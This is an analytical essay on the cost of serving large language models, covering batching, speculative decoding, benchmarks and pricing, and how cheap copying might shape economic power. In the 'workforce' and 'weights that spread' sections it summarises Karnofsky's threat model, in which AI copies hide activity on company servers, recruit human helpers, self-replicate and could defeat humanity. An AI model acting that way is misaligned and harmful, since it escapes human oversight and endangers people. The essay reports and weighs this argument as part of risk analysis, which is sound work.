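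Erdil writes that he didn't fit the model to the data. That is true of the frontier, but not of the assumption he uses to predict which point on it providers will choose. He assumes that a token's value to customers rises with some power of the speed, and picks about the third power because it matches the market, though the captions to some of his tables give the fourth. With speculative decoding, short texts and H100s at $2 an hour, the preferred setup for Llama 3 70B then has seven chips and 136 streams. Each user gets 107 tokens a second at $0.27 per million tokens, which is about the same cost as in the single-chip example at three times the speed.

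### Ways to get more from the same hardware

Splitting a model over several chips helps with memory as well as speed. If the model in the example runs on two H200s, each chip holds half the weights, which leaves room for 258 streams instead of 86. The rent doubles but the number of streams triples, so in the ideal case the cost falls from $0.28 to $0.19 per million tokens at the same speed. If the operator keeps 86 streams instead, two chips would ideally give each user 68 tokens a second at no extra cost per token. But merging the chips' results adds at least 2.2 milliseconds per step, which lowers the speed to about 60 tokens a second and raises the cost to about $0.33 per million tokens.

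Operators can also put different layers on different chips, so that each token passes through the chips in turn. Pope and Erdil agree that this saves memory but doesn't speed up an answer.

A mixture-of-experts model always saves arithmetic, but it saves reading only in small batches, because different tokens need different experts. If each token uses one expert in 32 at random, a batch of 32 tokens needs 64 per cent of the experts, and a batch of 100 needs 96 per cent. The chips then read nearly all the weights but do only a small part of the arithmetic, and it takes a much larger batch to keep them busy. Pope gives a rule for the batch at which arithmetic and reading the weights take equally long:

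streams ≈ 300 × total weights ÷ active weights

The 300 is the approximate ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth on most GPUs. Pope multiplies it by 8, the ratio of total to active weights he uses for DeepSeek's models, and gets about 2,400 streams. DeepSeek-V3's ratio is about 18, which gives about 5,400 streams. Pope says that serving a model without batching can cost a thousand times as much, and that seems possible for a model like this with short texts. The dense model in the example runs out of memory long before batching could save that much.

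A large mixture-of-experts model needs many chips. The usual method is to put different experts on different chips and send each token to the chips that hold the experts it needs. Nvidia connects 72 of its Blackwell GPUs closely enough in one rack for this to work well, but connections between racks are about eight times slower, so the size of a rack limits how large a layer of experts can be. In Erdil's calculations, DeepSeek-V3 still costs less to serve and runs faster than Llama 3.1 405B, which has fewer weights in total. DeepSeek-V3 costs $1.10 per million tokens at 116 tokens a second, and Llama costs $1.31 at 61.

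Prefill and decode can interfere with each other when they share a chip. In the single-chip example, prefill for a 5,000-token prompt takes about a third of a second, during which 86 users would miss about 12 tokens each. *DistServe* (2024) proposes separate pools of hardware for the two phases, so that a new prompt doesn't interrupt answers already in progress. Each pool can then use the batch size and division of work that suit it, but the operator needs the right number of machines in each. *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) tested one machine for prefill with one for decode on reasoning models, which write very long answers. Performance got worse, with the decode machine unable to keep up and the prefill machine idle most of the time. A different ratio might well have helped, but the serving software didn't support one.

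An operator can also skip some prefill. Many requests begin with the same standing instructions, and each new message in a chat follows text that the model has already processed. If the server keeps the KV cache for that text, it has to process only what is new. Keeping caches in the accelerator's memory would take space from active streams, so servers often move them to the host computer's slower memory, and some use disks. On the podcast, Patel recalls that developers charge about a tenth of the normal price for cached input. Reusing a cache doesn't reduce the work of decode, since the chip still has to read the whole cache for every new token.

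Speculative decoding uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, much as it would process a prompt. Tokens are accepted in order, each with a probability that depends on the probabilities the two models assigned to it. At the first rejection, the large model supplies a replacement token and the rest of the draft is discarded. The acceptance rule ensures that any given text is exactly as probable as if the large model had generated it alone.

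If the large model accepts each token with probability *a*, a draft of *k* tokens gives on average

(1 − *a*^*k*) ÷ (1 − *a*) tokens per pass

Erdil finds acceptance rates between 0.7 and 0.9 for pairs of Llama models. At 0.8, a draft of five tokens yields about 3.4 tokens per read of the large model's weights. Drafting also takes time, so the speedup is smaller than that. He calculates that, at a fixed cost per token, speculative decoding makes Llama 3 70B 66 per cent faster and doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B. The gain depends on spare arithmetic capacity, so it shrinks when a very large batch already keeps the chips busy.

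Using fewer bits for each weight reduces the amount of data the hardware must read from memory. In Erdil's model, Llama 3 70B costs $0.70 per million tokens with 16-bit weights, $0.37 with 8-bit and $0.23 with 4-bit, and it runs faster with each reduction. These figures don't measure answer quality, which can suffer if the operator rounds the weights too coarsely.

### From one copy to millions of users

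Most of these savings come from sharing the weights within one copy, and they end when the memory is full or the arithmetic takes as long as reading from memory. After that, adding another stream to the batch only makes everyone wait longer. Erdil shows that it is then better to start another copy, which is easy because copies don't have to communicate with each other.

The new copy needs its own accelerator, though, and can serve no more people than the old one. At 86 streams per chip, a million simultaneous streams need about 11,600 H200s, which cost about $35,000 an hour. Two million streams need twice as many chips, so the cost stays at $0.28 per million tokens. At 250 million tokens a second, the rate OpenAI reported for its API earlier in 2026, the example would require about 85,000 chips if the model wrote every token. OpenAI's actual number may differ, because some of those tokens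 are input, which needs less chip time, and because its models are different and may be much larger. A real service also needs more chips for prefill and for its busiest hours. Measurements such as those in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) show that the cost per token rises steeply when there are too few requests to fill a batch.

A small operator can still serve a dense 70-billion-parameter model about as cheaply as a large one if it can keep 86 streams running on its one chip. Sparse models need more streams. Pope estimates that a service needs about 2,000 at once, or 128,000 tokens a second, to run a large mixture-of-experts model efficiently. He puts this at about a thousandth of the traffic of Google's Gemini, which he remembers as hundreds of millions of tokens a second. Using DeepSeek-V3's actual ratio of weights, the minimum would be two or three times higher. Many companies could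 reach that scale, but few universities or hobbyists.

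## Economic theory: what cheap copying is predicted to do to power

Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, and the chips that trained the model can then run it for many people. Writers on AI draw conflicting conclusions about power from these facts. Some expect a developer to command an enormous AI workforce as soon as training ends, while others expect the cost of training to leave the market to a few suppliers. Finished models might also spread to anyone who wants them, or whoever owns the most chips might hold the most power. The outcome depends largely on how much computing a useful task takes compared with training the model.

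### A workforce on the training hardware

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the size of such a workforce in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes. He imagines an AI system, built around 2036, that can do almost anything a person can do while working remotely at a computer. He assumes that training it takes 10³⁰ FLOP and running it takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The computing power used for training would then be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, or to run several hundred million copies for one year. That many copies would equal 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The AIs could then earn money to rent more chips, and look for ways to run more copies on the chips they already have.

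Karnofsky worries mainly that the AIs themselves would hold this power. He argues that a population of that size could defeat humanity if it worked together to do so, even if its members had no more than human abilities. People could try to switch off the servers, but he expects the AIs could recruit human allies to rent other servers for them, or hide their activity on a company's machines. If the AIs stayed obedient, their owner would have a supply of labour that no ordinary employer could match.

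Karnofsky's figures come from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates the compute needed for such a system. For the compute needed to run it, he uses a tenth of the report's central estimate, though he writes that using its central assumptions throughout would give even more copies. Other assumptions give far fewer. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the economics of automation, starts from an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of 3 × 10²² FLOP a year, and raises this to 10²⁴ because the brain is very efficient. If each worker needed that much compute, Karnofsky's training compute would support one million workers for a year. *GATE* allows for an error of a factor of 100 in either direction.

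DeepSeek-V3 gives an even smaller number. Its training took as much computation as processing 44 trillion tokens, enough to run one stream at 20 tokens a second for about 70,000 years. That is over 4,000 times less than Karnofsky's 300 million, and a stream of DeepSeek-V3 can't replace a skilled worker. The difference comes from the length of the training text. Since training takes as much arithmetic as processing that text three times, a developer would have to train on about 67 quadrillion tokens to reach Karnofsky's ratio at 20 tokens a second. The internet has far less text than that, so most of the training would have to use another method, such as reinforcement learning on very long tasks.

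Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, makes a more detailed estimate for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. By the end of 2027, the leading company in the scenario runs about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6 per cent of its compute. A later table lists 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, which is at most about half the total output implied by the earlier figures. Dean counts copies by multiplying the number of loaded models by their average batch size, so each copy is one stream in a batch.

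The forecast relies on a hypothetical inference chip with 17.8 terabytes of memory, more than 100 times as much as an H200. Dean calculates that 1,000 of these chips could run a model with 10 trillion weights for 440,000 streams at 45 tokens a second, if each stream has 20,000 tokens of text. The company could instead spread each copy over ten chips and serve 1,000 streams at 1,350 tokens a second. That would make each stream 30 times as fast but cut total output to about a fifteenth, so running a million copies at the higher speed would take far more hardware.

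Memory also limits how many streams today's chips can run. The arithmetic DeepSeek's training cluster did in 57 days would be enough to run about 450,000 simultaneous streams at 20 tokens a second for the same period. But the cluster's 2,048 chips have about 164 terabytes of memory, and the KV cache takes 70 kilobytes per token. At 5,000 tokens per stream, the caches would fill nearly all of that memory, before counting the model's weights. An agent working on a long project might need 100,000 tokens, in which case at most 23,000 streams would fit. Better chips and smaller caches would raise this number, but an estimate based only on FLOP can easily be 20 times too high.

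A developer that rents its chips may have spent its whole budget on training, and would have to spend the same amount again to run the workforce for as long as Karnofsky describes. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that 10³⁰ FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars. Still, investors who paid for a speculative training run would probably pay for more computing once the model worked, and the price of computing would keep falling. A developer that owns its chips would mainly give up the chance to use them to serve customers or train the next model.

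*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates how many AI researchers OpenAI's existing inference hardware could support. It puts the hardware's capacity at around 10¹³ tokens a day. In a test on AI research tasks, models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the paper counts as one researcher's working day. That gives about 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. The capacity figure is plausible, since OpenAI's reported 15 billion tokens a minute through its API comes to about twice as many a day, though that total includes tokens the models read as well as those they write. But the estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models, and OpenAI would have to stop serving everyone else to run that many.

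A company might not want that many researchers. In Dean's forecast, the leading company spends 35 per cent of its compute on research experiments and only 6 per cent on the AIs that plan and analyse them. Dean keeps the AIs' share low because more AI researchers would have too little compute for their experiments. That seems right for AI research, where most ideas need testing on the same scarce chips, but this limit matters less for work such as writing software for customers.

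The prediction would gain support if a developer moved a large share of its chips to internal work soon after finishing a model, and the developer's output then grew roughly in proportion to the number of streams. The comparison with a workforce of millions would be misleading if the extra streams mostly waited for experiments or human decisions, or if each useful task took so much compute that only a few thousand could run at once.

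### Increasing returns and the number of suppliers

Twice as many workers usually produce about twice as much. The researcher Carl Shulman argued in a podcast interview, *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023* (2023), that doubling the compute used for AI could more than double its output, because a developer can use the extra compute to train a larger model as well as to run more instances. Each instance of the larger model then does better work.

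Epoch AI expresses the same idea in a formula. It assumes that doubling the compute that runs a given model doubles its output. It also assumes that a developer can make up for less training with more compute at inference. If it trains with a tenth of the compute, it needs 10^*c* times as much inference compute for the same output. From these two assumptions it follows that

output ∝ *I* × *T*^*c*

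where *I* is the inference compute and *T* the training compute. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that *c* is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. Its example compares four models, with *c* equal to 1:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Inference compute (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | Output compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 1 |
| B | 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 2 |
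| C | 2 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 2 |
| D | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 4 |

Model D uses twice as much compute as model A and produces four times as much output. More generally, doubling both kinds of compute multiplies output by 2^(1+*c*), so even with *c* at 0.5, output would rise 2.8-fold.

Epoch AI also imagines an economy in which AIs make the chips that run them. All output goes into making more chips, and the chips never wear out. With ordinary returns, the number of chips would grow at a constant percentage rate. In this economy, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^*c* each time training compute doubles, so growth keeps speeding up.

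These increasing returns can't continue forever. The formula would eventually require a model to produce an original token with less than about one operation, which is impossible. Developers can also usually trade training compute against inference compute only over a few orders of magnitude. Epoch AI shows that increasing returns can continue past that range if the developer expands both kinds of compute together, but only until further training stops improving performance on the task. It therefore expects increasing returns for some number of doublings. The example also leaves out prices. Four times as many answers may not earn four times as much if customers value the extra ones less.

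The formula describes how much a given amount of compute can produce, but does not by itself show how many companies will survive. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) examines that question using the ordinary economics of costs. Training a model is a large fixed cost, adapting it to a particular field is a smaller fixed cost, and each answer has a low variable cost.

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 per million tokens to run. A company that sells 1,000 trillion tokens before it replaces the model pays $2 per million, half of it for training. A rival with a similar model and a tenth of the sales pays $11. The larger company can charge $3, make a profit and leave its rival with heavy losses. It can also spread the training cost over several industries by selling the same model to hospitals, law firms and programmers.

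Korinek and Vipra argue that as frontier models become more expensive to train, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. This pushes the industry towards natural monopoly, where one company can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. But the market is also growing, and they don't know whether training costs or expected profits will grow faster. A leading developer may also extend its lead by using its best model to build the next one. They also worry that companies with power in related markets, such as cloud computing or office software, could combine with model developers and cut off rivals' access to chips or customers.

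Their description of the market in November 2024 seems to contradict this. When they circulated a first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. Just over a year later, 16 developers had overtaken the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking in which people compare two models' answers. Users preferred the top model's answer to the second-placed model's only about 55 per cent of the time. Elon Musk's xAI reached third place within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92 per cent in under 20 months, and many observers thought that the leading companies' prices barely covered their variable costs. Economists call this Bertrand competition, in which companies with near-identical products undercut each other until they make almost no profit.

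Korinek and Vipra reply that digital platforms went through a similar period. Many companies accepted years of losses because each hoped to dominate its market, and most eventually gave up. But two of the forces that helped the winners are weaker for generative AI. Unlike a social network, ChatGPT doesn't become much more useful to each person as others join, and user data is not the main source of improvement in models. I therefore expect habit and the cost of training to matter more than they did for social networks.

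A price war can happen whether or not the market ends up concentrated, so the number of competitors in a single year is weak evidence. The evidence for concentration would be stronger if training costs rose several-fold, developers dropped out, and the remaining ones raised prices well above their running costs without losing customers. If new companies kept catching up despite the higher costs, the prediction would look wrong.

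### Weights that spread

Economists call a good non-rivalrous if one person's use doesn't reduce the amount available to others. Model weights are non-rivalrous, so, as Korinek and Vipra point out, giving them away maximizes the benefit to users. Other companies can also adapt a free model and build on it. On this view, the expense of training is not a lasting barrier, because only one developer has to pay to train a model and then release it.

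Karnofsky describes a more alarming version, in which governments and companies deliberately run very few human-level AIs, but anyone able to rent a lot of computing power could still create many of them. A single AI that broke into enough servers could make a few copies of itself, find human helpers and earn money to rent more servers. Controlling the original developer would not prevent this once the weights were somewhere else.

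Whoever gets a model's weights saves a lot of money. DeepSeek-V3's 671 gigabytes fit on one server with eight H200 chips, which would cost $24 an hour to rent at the $3 per chip assumed earlier. DeepSeek valued its training run at $5.576 million. Someone who downloads the weights could rent the server day and night for 26 years before spending that much.

One server is enough for a laboratory, a small company or a criminal group, but not for a country. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that most AI compute already goes to running models, and that frontier models are too large to run efficiently at scale on household hardware. It also notes that the first groups to reproduce GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had either a lot of compute or large grants from those who did. Free weights remove the cost of training, but users still have to pay to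 run the model, and this may cost more for a newcomer with small batches.

The effect of releasing a model's weights depends on what people want to do with the model. A company that wants to compete with ChatGPT needs tens of thousands of chips, with or without free weights, but someone who wants help with one dangerous experiment may need only a few hours on a rented server. Released weights could therefore spread the ability to do harm more widely than the ability to run a large business.

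Whether developers give away their weights also depends on their interests. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta earned its money from advertising, so giving away its Llama models did not undercut its main business. The first Llama was also clearly weaker than the best models, and releasing it openly was the only way to matter in the market. A company in the lead has less reason to release its weights. Meta's licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which kept rival social networks from benefiting. Korinek and Vipra add that open release might stop being acceptable if models became dangerous enough.

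If capability is spreading, open-weight models should stay close behind the best closed ones, and independent companies should use them to serve a substantial share of users. This prediction would be less credible if the gap widened, or if organisations with access to good free weights still bought most of their answers from a few large developers.

### Training less and computing more for each answer

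So far, the cost of an answer has been small and more or less fixed for a given model. But a developer can choose how much to spend on training and how much on each answer. It can train a smaller model on more text than would be most efficient for training alone, which makes training more expensive but every later answer cheaper. Or it can spend more on each answer, by having a model write a long chain of reasoning or by generating many separate attempts and picking the best one.

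Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, an article by Ege Erdil, lists estimates of how far each method can trade training compute for inference compute. If answers are easy to check, as with a computer program that either passes its tests or fails, it may be possible to cut training compute a thousandfold in exchange for up to a millionfold increase in inference compute. If answers are hard to check, the limit is about a tenfold cut for a 28-fold increase. As a rule of thumb, Erdil assumes that using ten times as much of one kind of compute cuts the other to a tenth.

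He concludes that developers should use similar amounts of compute for training and inference. For example, a developer might use 1 unit for training and 100 for inference, or 101 in total. If it trained with 10 units instead, it would need only 10 for inference to give its users the same quality, for a total of 20.

The rate of exchange may not be one to one. If multiplying training compute by 10^*β* divides the necessary inference compute by 10^*α*, the total compute after a step of size *t* towards more inference is

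10^(−*βt*) × *T* + 10^(*αt*) × *I*

At the cheapest combination, a very small step in either direction makes no difference to the total. That is the case when *αI* = *βT*, so the best share for training is

*α* ÷ (*α* + *β*)

If a tenfold increase in training compute cuts inference compute by a factor of 100, then *α* is 2, *β* is 1, and the developer should use two thirds of its compute for training. For the best split to give one of the two ten times as much compute as the other, a tenfold increase in the larger would have to cut the smaller by a factor of 10 billion. Erdil finds no evidence of a tradeoff that extreme.

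The result could fail if developers run out of ways to make inference cheaper. Once a model is as small as it can be for a given quality, more training no longer reduces the cost of its answers, and inference can become the larger expense as the number of users grows. Developers also have to decide how much to spend on training before they know how many people will use the model. A developer that expects 10 million users and gets a billion will spend far more on inference than the formula's optimum, at least until its next model.

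Forecasters disagree about how companies actually split compute between training and inference. Dean estimates that OpenAI used 40 per cent of its compute for training in 2024 and 33 per cent for serving customers, with most of the rest going to synthetic data. This is close to Erdil's prediction. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) also uses 40 per cent for training, but notes that *GATE* puts the share at 90 per cent in 2024, falling to 70 per cent in 2028. By Erdil's formula, a 90 per cent share would be efficient only if ten times more training compute cut inference compute by a factor of a billion. However, the forecasts use different categories, and companies' accounts are better evidence than any of the forecasts.

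### Power for the owners of chips

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord considers what happens if developers keep increasing the compute used for each answer (inference compute) while training grows slowly. He cites estimates that ten times as much inference compute can improve performance as much as three to ten times as much pre-training, the main stage of training. The gains often level off after inference compute has grown by a few orders of magnitude.

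In that case, the AI workforce available at the end of training would be much smaller. Ord starts from an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a developer could run "millions" of copies on its training chips. If each copy needed 100 times as much compute to reach the same ability, the developer could run only tens of thousands. The first AIs to match human workers might even cost more than the people they could replace. Society would then have some time to study them before they became cheap enough to use everywhere.

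Weights would lose some of their importance too, because a thief or a company with a free model would still have to pay for large amounts of inference. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an early version of the argument, states that rapid growth in inference would lower the importance of open-weight models. By October 2025, Ord had changed this to "somewhat lower". The weaker claim seems more accurate, since someone who needs only a few very good answers can afford to spend heavily on each. That much inference compute might make a weaker model good enough for a dangerous task, so misuse could become easier.

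Customers with more money would get better answers from the same model. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord recalls Andy Warhol's remark that the president and a man on the street drink the same Coke. He thinks the era of everyone getting the same product is over for AI, and points to OpenAI's introduction of a subscription at ten times the price. The difference could become much larger, because a customer might spend 1,000 times as much on a hard mathematical problem as on a simple question.

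It's less clear that power would move to a few chip owners. By one estimate, Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs in early 2024, when Korinek and Vipra were writing. Dean expects each of the two or three largest AI companies to use 15 to 20 per cent of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027, up from 5 to 10 per cent. But Ord points out that inference, unlike training, can run in many separate data centres, so more companies could provide it. Governments would find it harder to monitor them, and controls on chip exports would probably work less well.

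Using more inference for each answer could also weaken the advantage of size. In the earlier example, training cost $1 billion and running the model cost $1 per million tokens, so each million tokens cost the large company $2 in total and the small one $11. If the same amount of finished text took 100 times as much inference, those totals would be $101 and $110. The small company's costs would then be only about 9 per cent higher, provided that it could rent chips at the same price and keep them equally busy. This supports Ord's suggestion that smaller companies might be able to compete.

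Rules that depend on training compute would become less reliable. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times as much inference and performs like one trained with 10²⁷. He would keep the thresholds, since the most capable systems will probably still have large training runs, but wants regulators to test models with a realistic amount of inference compute.

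Developers may also be able to make expensive answers cheap again by having a model reason at length, then training another model to give the same answers directly. Ord describes how DeepMind repeated this process many times with its Go program, AlphaGo Zero. The model suggested promising moves, and a search program called it thousands of times to look further ahead. DeepMind then trained the model to choose the moves that the search had found, and the improved model made the next search stronger. After 40 days the program had a rating of 5,185, when the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search, the model still reached 3,055, about the level of a professional.

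AlphaGo Zero is evidence for both sides. Training had produced a model that could play at a professional level without searching, but search still added more than 2,000 Elo points. Language models are a harder case because many of their tasks have no clear winner, and as of October 2025 Ord had not seen developers apply the full process to them successfully. If it works, the extra compute becomes part of training, and many copies of the finished model can again be run cheaply.

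The price of high-quality answers over time would help show whether power depends more on owning chips or on controlling model weights. If a model's best results keep costing many times more than its ordinary ones, and customers with more compute keep getting results that others with the same weights can't, chip owners are gaining power. If developers can soon offer the same quality at the ordinary price, control of the weights will matter more.

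## Controlled benchmarks: how load and speed change the cost of an answer

In the single-chip example, a million tokens cost about $12 with one user and $0.28 with 86. These figures are based on the assumption that the chip always reads memory at its advertised speed and the batch is always full. A serving benchmark replaces this assumption with measurements. The tester loads one model onto a fixed set of chips, and a second program simulates users by sending prompts at a chosen rate. It records how long each request waits for its first token, how quickly the rest follow, and how many tokens the chips produce in total. The tester then repeats the run at a higher rate. Only the load changes between runs, so any large difference in cost or waiting time must be due to the load.

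The cost comes from dividing the rent by the output:

cost per million tokens = hourly rent × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second)

### A nearly idle chip and a busy one

*Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, a June 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Chitral Patil, applies this method to three open-weight models. Llama 3.1 8B is dense, meaning that it uses all of its 8 billion weights for every token. The other two are mixture-of-experts models: Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 3 billion of its 30 billion weights, and Mixtral 8x7B uses 12.9 billion of 46.7 billion. Patil ran each with 16-bit and 8-bit weights on Nvidia H100s, at seven loads from 1 to 200 requests a second. Every prompt had 512 tokens of random text and every answer had 256 tokens. The rent was Microsoft's list price of $6.98 an hour per chip. These are some of the results for Llama with 16-bit weights:

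| Requests per second | Cost per million output tokens | Median wait for first token | Wait exceeded by 1% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.60 | 0.04 s | 0.05 s |
| 10 | $0.79 | 0.05 s | 0.08 s |
| 25 | $0.37 | 0.11 s | 0.26 s |
| 50 | $0.32 | 0.42 s | 0.99 s |
| 100 | $0.31 | 2.6 s | 5.0 s |

The number of requests in progress equals the arrival rate multiplied by the time each one takes. At one request a second, an answer takes less than two seconds, so the chip usually works on only one or two at a time. The cost per answer falls by a factor of 24 as the load rises, and most of the saving comes before users would notice any delay. Beyond 50 requests a second, more traffic only lengthens the queue.

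For the six combinations of model and precision, the nearly idle chip cost between 17.5 and 36.3 times as much per token as the busy one. These ratios depend on the lowest request rate tested. At one request a second, a chip produces about 256 tokens a second because the requests call for no more, so Llama and Qwen both cost $7.60. At one request every ten seconds, the cost would be $76 and the largest ratio 363. The benchmark measures how much a chip can produce, and how long users then have to wait, only at high load.

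The assumed rent affects every dollar figure but cancels out of the ratios. Patil estimates that reserved or interruptible capacity costs 0.3 to 0.7 times the list price. On the older A100, at $3.67 an hour, the ratios were only 7.0 to 11.4 because the A100 produces less when busy. Patil attributes the lower ratios partly to the lower rent, but rent can't affect them, since it is the same in the idle and busy runs.

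An operator that promises fast answers can't use the cheapest setting. If 99 per cent of requests must get their first token within 0.3 seconds and later tokens no more than 0.05 seconds apart, Llama with 16-bit weights costs 18 per cent more than its minimum, and Mixtral 91 per cent more. The Mixtral figure is probably too high, because the model met the limits at 10 requests a second but not at 25, and Patil tested no rates in between.

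Artificial traffic makes the results easy to repeat, and costs varied by less than a third of a per cent across three repeats of one setup. But it leaves out much of what users do, some of which Patil tested separately. Sending requests to Qwen in irregular bursts changed the cost by less than 1 per cent. Text length had a much larger effect, and at 25 requests a second, each output token cost 2.4 to 2.7 times as much with 4,096-token prompts and 1,024-token answers.

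In a simulated working day, the load rose from 1 to 50 requests a second and fell again. Even in the cheapest minute, costs were 4.5 to 12 times the benchmark's minimum. Patil attributes this to idle time within the averaging window, but that is hard to reconcile with a minute at peak load. I would trust the shape of the curve more than the exact minimum.

Splitting a model over more chips can also make it more expensive to run, in contrast to the earlier calculation. When Patil moved Mixtral from two A100s to four, output rose by a third while the rent doubled, so each token cost 50 per cent more. The A100s had slower connections than the H100s, and Mixtral already fitted on two A100s.

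Load had a smaller effect in a test with medical questions. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Zhuang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) ran the 30-billion-parameter model WiNGPT-3.5 on two Nvidia A800s. The model completed 2,993 tasks in 2,034 seconds when it handled 8 requests at a time and in 774 seconds when it handled 48, so the cost per task fell by a factor of 2.6. The first run produced 17 per cent more text, so the cost per output token fell by a factor of only about 2.2. Each user's output slowed from 57 to 21 tokens a second.

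The test started at eight requests, when each reading of the weights already served several requests, so it missed the smaller loads, where costs are highest. The team calls 48 requests the best setting and describes a sharp drop in performance beyond it. Its table shows that 64 requests were cheaper still, but each user then got fewer than 20 tokens a second, the team's minimum. The best setting therefore depends on the speed users will accept. The team estimated its rent of $0.79 an hour per chip from the purchase price, while cloud companies charged $2.82 to $5.64 for comparable hardware.

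### Better software helps busy chips most

These benchmarks used vLLM, which combines continuous batching with memory paging. Patil traces continuous batching to Orca, a system that Yu, Jeong and colleagues presented in 2022. Memory paging, which vLLM added a year later, produced the two- to fourfold gain already described.

Several later systems reduce the remaining waste, and *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (Wu and Deng, 2026) surveys many of them. Sarathi-Serve splits long prompts into pieces and processes each piece together with other users' decode steps, so a long document no longer stops everyone else's answers. SGLang reuses the KV cache when requests begin with the same text. Other methods, such as SnapKV, save memory by keeping only the parts of the cache that seem important, but they have to predict which parts the model will need later.

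Patil found that reusing shared text in vLLM cut costs by 20 to 22 per cent at 100 requests a second but made almost no difference at 10 or fewer. Using 8-bit weights also helped mainly under heavy load. It raised the H100's maximum output by 31 per cent for Llama and by about 70 per cent for the other two models, but hardly changed the cost at one request a second. Such improvements therefore widen the gap in cost per token between busy and idle operators, because an operator with little traffic doesn't use the extra capacity and pays the same rent for the same few tokens.

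### What chipmakers and cloud companies report

The largest public set of serving benchmarks is MLPerf, run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Companies test their own systems, and MLCommons organises peer review and audits. In its newer test, MLPerf Endpoints, a program sends requests over a network to any model service and gradually increases how many are in progress at once (MLCommons, 2026). Companies may change their settings for each load. They must submit at least seven measurements per curve, according to an article from the software company Nutanix. The published charts don't smooth the line between measurements, because smoothing could suggest speeds that no system reached.

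Results from November 2026 show how much speed can cost. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports two measurements for Nvidia's Vera Rubin hardware:

| Requests in progress | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | First-token wait exceeded by 10% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 160.9 | 804 | 0.2 s |
| 1,536 | 31.9 | 48,929 | 9.2 s |

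With five requests, each user gets text five times as fast, but total output is 61 times lower. If both systems had the same number of chips, each token would cost 61 times as much. The article describes them only as belonging to the "same platform class", so the true cost ratio could differ.

For the July round, CoreWeave, which rents out accelerators, ran the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, on 68 Nvidia Blackwell chips. With 16,384 requests in progress, the system produced 441,740 tokens a second, or 27 for each user. That is about 6,500 tokens a second per chip, slightly more than Patil got from an H100 with the 16-bit version of Llama, which has only 8 billion weights. The tests used different chips and texts, so this is not a direct comparison, but it shows that a service with enough users can get high output per chip from a very large model. CoreWeave published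 the result to advertise its service, and MLCommons verified the total but not the figure per chip.

An older MLPerf test compares two kinds of service on the same hardware. In the offline version, all the requests are available from the start and no user is waiting. In the server version, requests arrive at random and the system must meet limits on waiting time. In April 2026, NVIDIA reported that DeepSeek-R1 ran at 2.49 million tokens a second in the offline version and 1.56 million in the server version. According to StorageReview, both results came from 288 chips. Meeting the time limits therefore made each token 60 per cent more expensive.

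Companies choose which tests to enter, so these results show what expert teams can achieve on hardware they want to sell. Nvidia was the only chipmaker with results for every model in the April round, and taekim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* reports that Google didn't enter its latest chip. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* warns that the companies' results are only partly comparable because they used different systems, models and scenarios. The language models in these tests have public weights. Providers of closed models have to share hardware between users in much the same way, but their costs could be quite different.

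### What customers pay for speed

Developers' prices follow the same general pattern. Patil lists standard prices from 9 June 2026 per million output tokens: $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, $15 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $12 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Input tokens cost a fifth or a sixth as much, which makes sense because a chip can process a prompt in parallel.

Customers who can wait, usually for up to a day, pay about half the standard price. In Nvidia's test, removing the time limits cut the cost per token by 38 per cent. A developer can also run delayed work at night on chips that would otherwise be idle, so a half-price service may well be profitable.

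OpenAI charges six times the standard price for the "Ultrafast" tier of GPT-6 Astra. If the usual discount for delayed work also applies to this model, Ultrafast customers pay 12 times as much per token as customers who accept a delay. OpenAI probably doesn't reach the tier's 300 tokens a second through smaller batches alone, since Vera Rubin reached only 161 with five requests, though with a different model. OpenAI could also spread each copy of the model over more chips, use speculative decoding or run the model on another kind of chip.

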